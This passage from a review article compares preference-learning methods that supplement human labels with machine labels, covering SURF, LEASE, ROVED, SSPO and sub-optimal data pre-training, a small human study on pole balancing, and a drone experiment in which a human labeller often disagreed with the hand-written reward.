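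The table gives the papers' own claims. "Trusted labels" are those from a person or from whatever stood in for one.

| Case | Estimator | What it learned from | Who labelled | Trusted labels | Machine labels | Saving claimed | Where quality fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Reward model only | All comparisons so far (latest 3,000 in games) | Contractors, authors, scripts | 700 for robots, 5,500 for games | None | Feedback on under 1% of interactions | All labels collected at the start |
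| Cao and colleagues | Regression model | The teacher's grades | Most likely a script | 980 | 420 | Up to 30% of labels | At 30% predicted in Cheetah, at 50% in general |
| Zhan and colleagues | Classifier of single segments | Human comparisons | People, at least at first | About 60 to 600 | 525 over 200 episodes | 84% and 99.8% of human time | Cheetah, with 50 machine labels per 100 episodes instead of 175 |
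| SURF | The reward model itself | The teacher's labels and its own confident ones | A script | 50 to 10,000 | At most four per teacher label in a batch | About five sixths of PEBBLE's queries on one task | Confidence threshold lowered to 0.95 |
| LEASE | Three reward models | 100 labels, then filtered labels on simulated clips | Crowd workers for walking robots, a script for the hand | 100 | Depends on the filter | 100 labels in place of 2,000 | No filter, on three of four datasets |
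| Ghosh and colleagues (ROVED) | Vision-language embedding model | Captioned images, trusted labels, the agent's own actions | Almost certainly a script | Set for each task | The rest of 30,000 | 50% to 80% of PEBBLE's queries | Late in training, without adaptation |
| SSPO | The language model in training | Labelled pairs and single answers | An AI system | 611 in the smallest run | 20,786 | 1% of the labels beats ordinary methods with 10% | Wrong guess at the share of good answers |

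### Sixteen people and a swinging pole

Among the six systems that use machine labels, only Zhan and colleagues' apparently had people labelling while the agent trained. LEASE used stored answers from crowd workers for half of its datasets. The field as a whole does only a little better. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that 22 had tested their method on people other than the authors. (The true count may be slightly higher, because they list RIME among the rest, although five students judged backflips for it.)

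Their own method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), is one of the few that researchers have tested with people at equal label budgets. It needs no estimator. SDP collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour and assumes that all of it is bad:

1. It gives every step the lowest possible reward, usually zero, and trains the reward model to predict that.
2. It puts the same steps into the agent's stored experience and lets the agent train briefly.
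3. The person then starts comparing clips, which now show somewhat different behaviour from the random steps that the reward model has already learned to score low.

The assumption held well in Cheetah, where no random step earned more than 0.007 out of 1. In Quadruped, some random steps earned almost 1, so the zeros were sometimes badly wrong. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and tested them on nine tasks with a scripted teacher. Even so, SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of 36 comparisons, and it did not significantly worsen either in any comparison. The methods without SDP had the same random data but were not pre-trained on the zeros.

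Sixteen people then compared clips of an agent trying to balance a swinging pole upright. Seven made 40 comparisons per method on one version of the task, twelve made 48 per method on a version with the pole on a moving cart, and three of them did both. Each person gave preferences for one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE. SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in speed of learning or in final performance. On the cart task, it did about as well with human preferences as with scripted ones.

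This is encouraging, but the tasks are simple, and the instructions nearly gave participants the script's rule by advising them to prefer the clip in which the pole had swung higher. With only seven participants, the study is also too small to show much about differences between people. On the simpler task, the average final score was 642 for participants with a background in computer science and 328 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

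### A reward that its own designer disagreed with

A drone experiment gave a much less reassuring result. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops, then flew the policies on a real 220-gram one. One person compared 1,064 pairs of clips and gave 1,000 usable labels. Merk and colleagues later used their hand-written reward for the same manoeuvre to check how a scripted teacher would have answered.

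| | Person chose first clip | Person chose second clip | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward higher for first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward higher for second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Two labellers choosing independently, each favouring the first clip as often as these did, would agree on about 50%. The person who compared the clips had also designed the reward.

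Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward doesn't capture qualities such as smoothness and timing, and that poor labelling didn't cause the gap. The first claim is plausible, but they didn't repeat any pairs or use a second annotator, so they can't rule out inconsistent answers. Ordinary carelessness would hardly explain the gap. A person who makes mistakes on 12% of answers, the rate implied by Lyu and colleagues' repeated pairs, would still agree 88% of the time with a script that matched their taste perfectly. However, the system chose many of the drone pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are probably harder than average.

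Visibility may also matter. The hand-written reward penalises jerky control commands, which nobody can see in a video, and any movement out of the plane of the loop, which is hard to judge from a camera that faces the loop. Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2017 by removing the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks, because a person can't see torque. They also gave their contractors criteria that resembled the rewards. Their finding that human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as scripted ones therefore comes from tasks on which people and scripts had good reason to agree.

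Despite the disagreement over clips, policies trained on the hand-written reward, on scripted labels and on human labels all flew the loops on the real quadrotor. The same person also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which no reward existed. But Merk and colleagues' main result comes from scripted labels. Their method reaches 88.4% of the performance of training on the true reward, compared with 55.2% for an older method, and performance is measured by the same reward that its designer contradicted in 39% of pairs.

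### What carries over from scripts to people

Results from scripted labellers seem most likely to carry over to human labellers when success is easy to see and people are told what to look for, as in the pole task, but they are a poor guide where style matters.

A person's answers may also be harder for a label-saving estimator to predict than a scripted teacher's. A scripted teacher usually computes its answer from the same numbers the estimator receives, such as joint angles and speeds, so there is a correct rule for the estimator to learn. A person's answer may depend on the camera angle or on an impression of smoothness, and an estimator that receives only the numbers could lack the information it needs. None of the seven cases measures how accurately an estimator predicts the answers of the person it learned from. Zhan and colleagues came closest, but they checked their classifier against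 a script.

Labelling time also differs when people give the labels. Cao and colleagues assume 1 second per label in estimating that their method saves 7 minutes a run, but Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds. The drone session lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes, or 16 seconds per comparison, because it included the agent's training. Sessions in the SDP study lasted 1 to 1.5 hours for 80 to 96 comparisons, or 38 to 68 seconds each, including instructions and practice. At 5 seconds per judgement, the drone annotator would have spent less than a third of the session judging clips.

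Halving the number of labels therefore wouldn't halve the session if the person still had to wait between questions. An estimator that let the person leave early could save more time than you would expect from its label count. ROVED queries the trusted labeller every 3,000 steps until the budget runs out, so it needs fewer judgements but keeps the person on call until then.

### Where the cases agree

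Machine labels usually help most when human labels are scarce. SURF on Walker and SSPO on its toy task both gained most with the fewest labels. SDP's success with 40 to 48 human preferences fits this pattern, although its extra labels come from a rule. But SURF did worse than PEBBLE in Bai and colleagues' tests, some of which used only 100 queries, and SSPO's lead over imitation was larger with more labelled pairs. Having few human labels leaves more room for improvement but also gives the estimator less to learn from.

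Filtering labels matters in every robot system where it was tested, and a good part of its benefit comes from preventing bad labels from hurting performance. Loosening the confidence threshold hurt SURF's performance, and unfiltered labels often hurt LEASE's. ROVED provides weaker evidence on this point because its ablation removed the filter and pair selection together.

The need for fresh human labels has the broadest support. The evidence includes the Pong agent that rallied forever, ROVED's decline without adaptation, and RLTHF's failure to improve much without human corrections. LEASE and SSPO collect no new human labels, but they learn from fixed data, so their results don't show how their estimators would perform if an agent kept producing new behaviour.

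### Where they part

The systems differ most in where the estimator gets information beyond the human labels. The two estimators from 2020 use only the labels. SURF adds the agent's unlabelled behaviour, LEASE adds a model of the environment, and ROVED and SSPO add earlier training on large collections of images or text. SDP adds one assumption, independent of the human labels, that random behaviour is bad.

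These sources fail in different ways. An environment model can be wrong about physics and a pretrained model about a particular person's preferences, while SDP's assumption can fail in any task where random behaviour is sometimes good.

The systems also differ greatly in what they do with a pair when the estimator is unsure. Cao and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and SSPO still train on it, though in the two robot systems a grade close to 0.5 weakens the label's effect. SURF and LEASE discard it. ROVED can send it to the trusted labeller, much as the 2017 system sent people the pairs on which its reward models disagreed.

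Of these choices, only asking a person brings in new information about what the person wants. But deferral selects the pairs on which a script is least like a person, so its reported savings most need a trial with human labellers. A suitable trial would give the same people's labels to two agents, one with the estimator and one without, as Muslimani and Taylor did for SDP and PEBBLE. It would also repeat some of the difficult pairs to see how often people change their minds.
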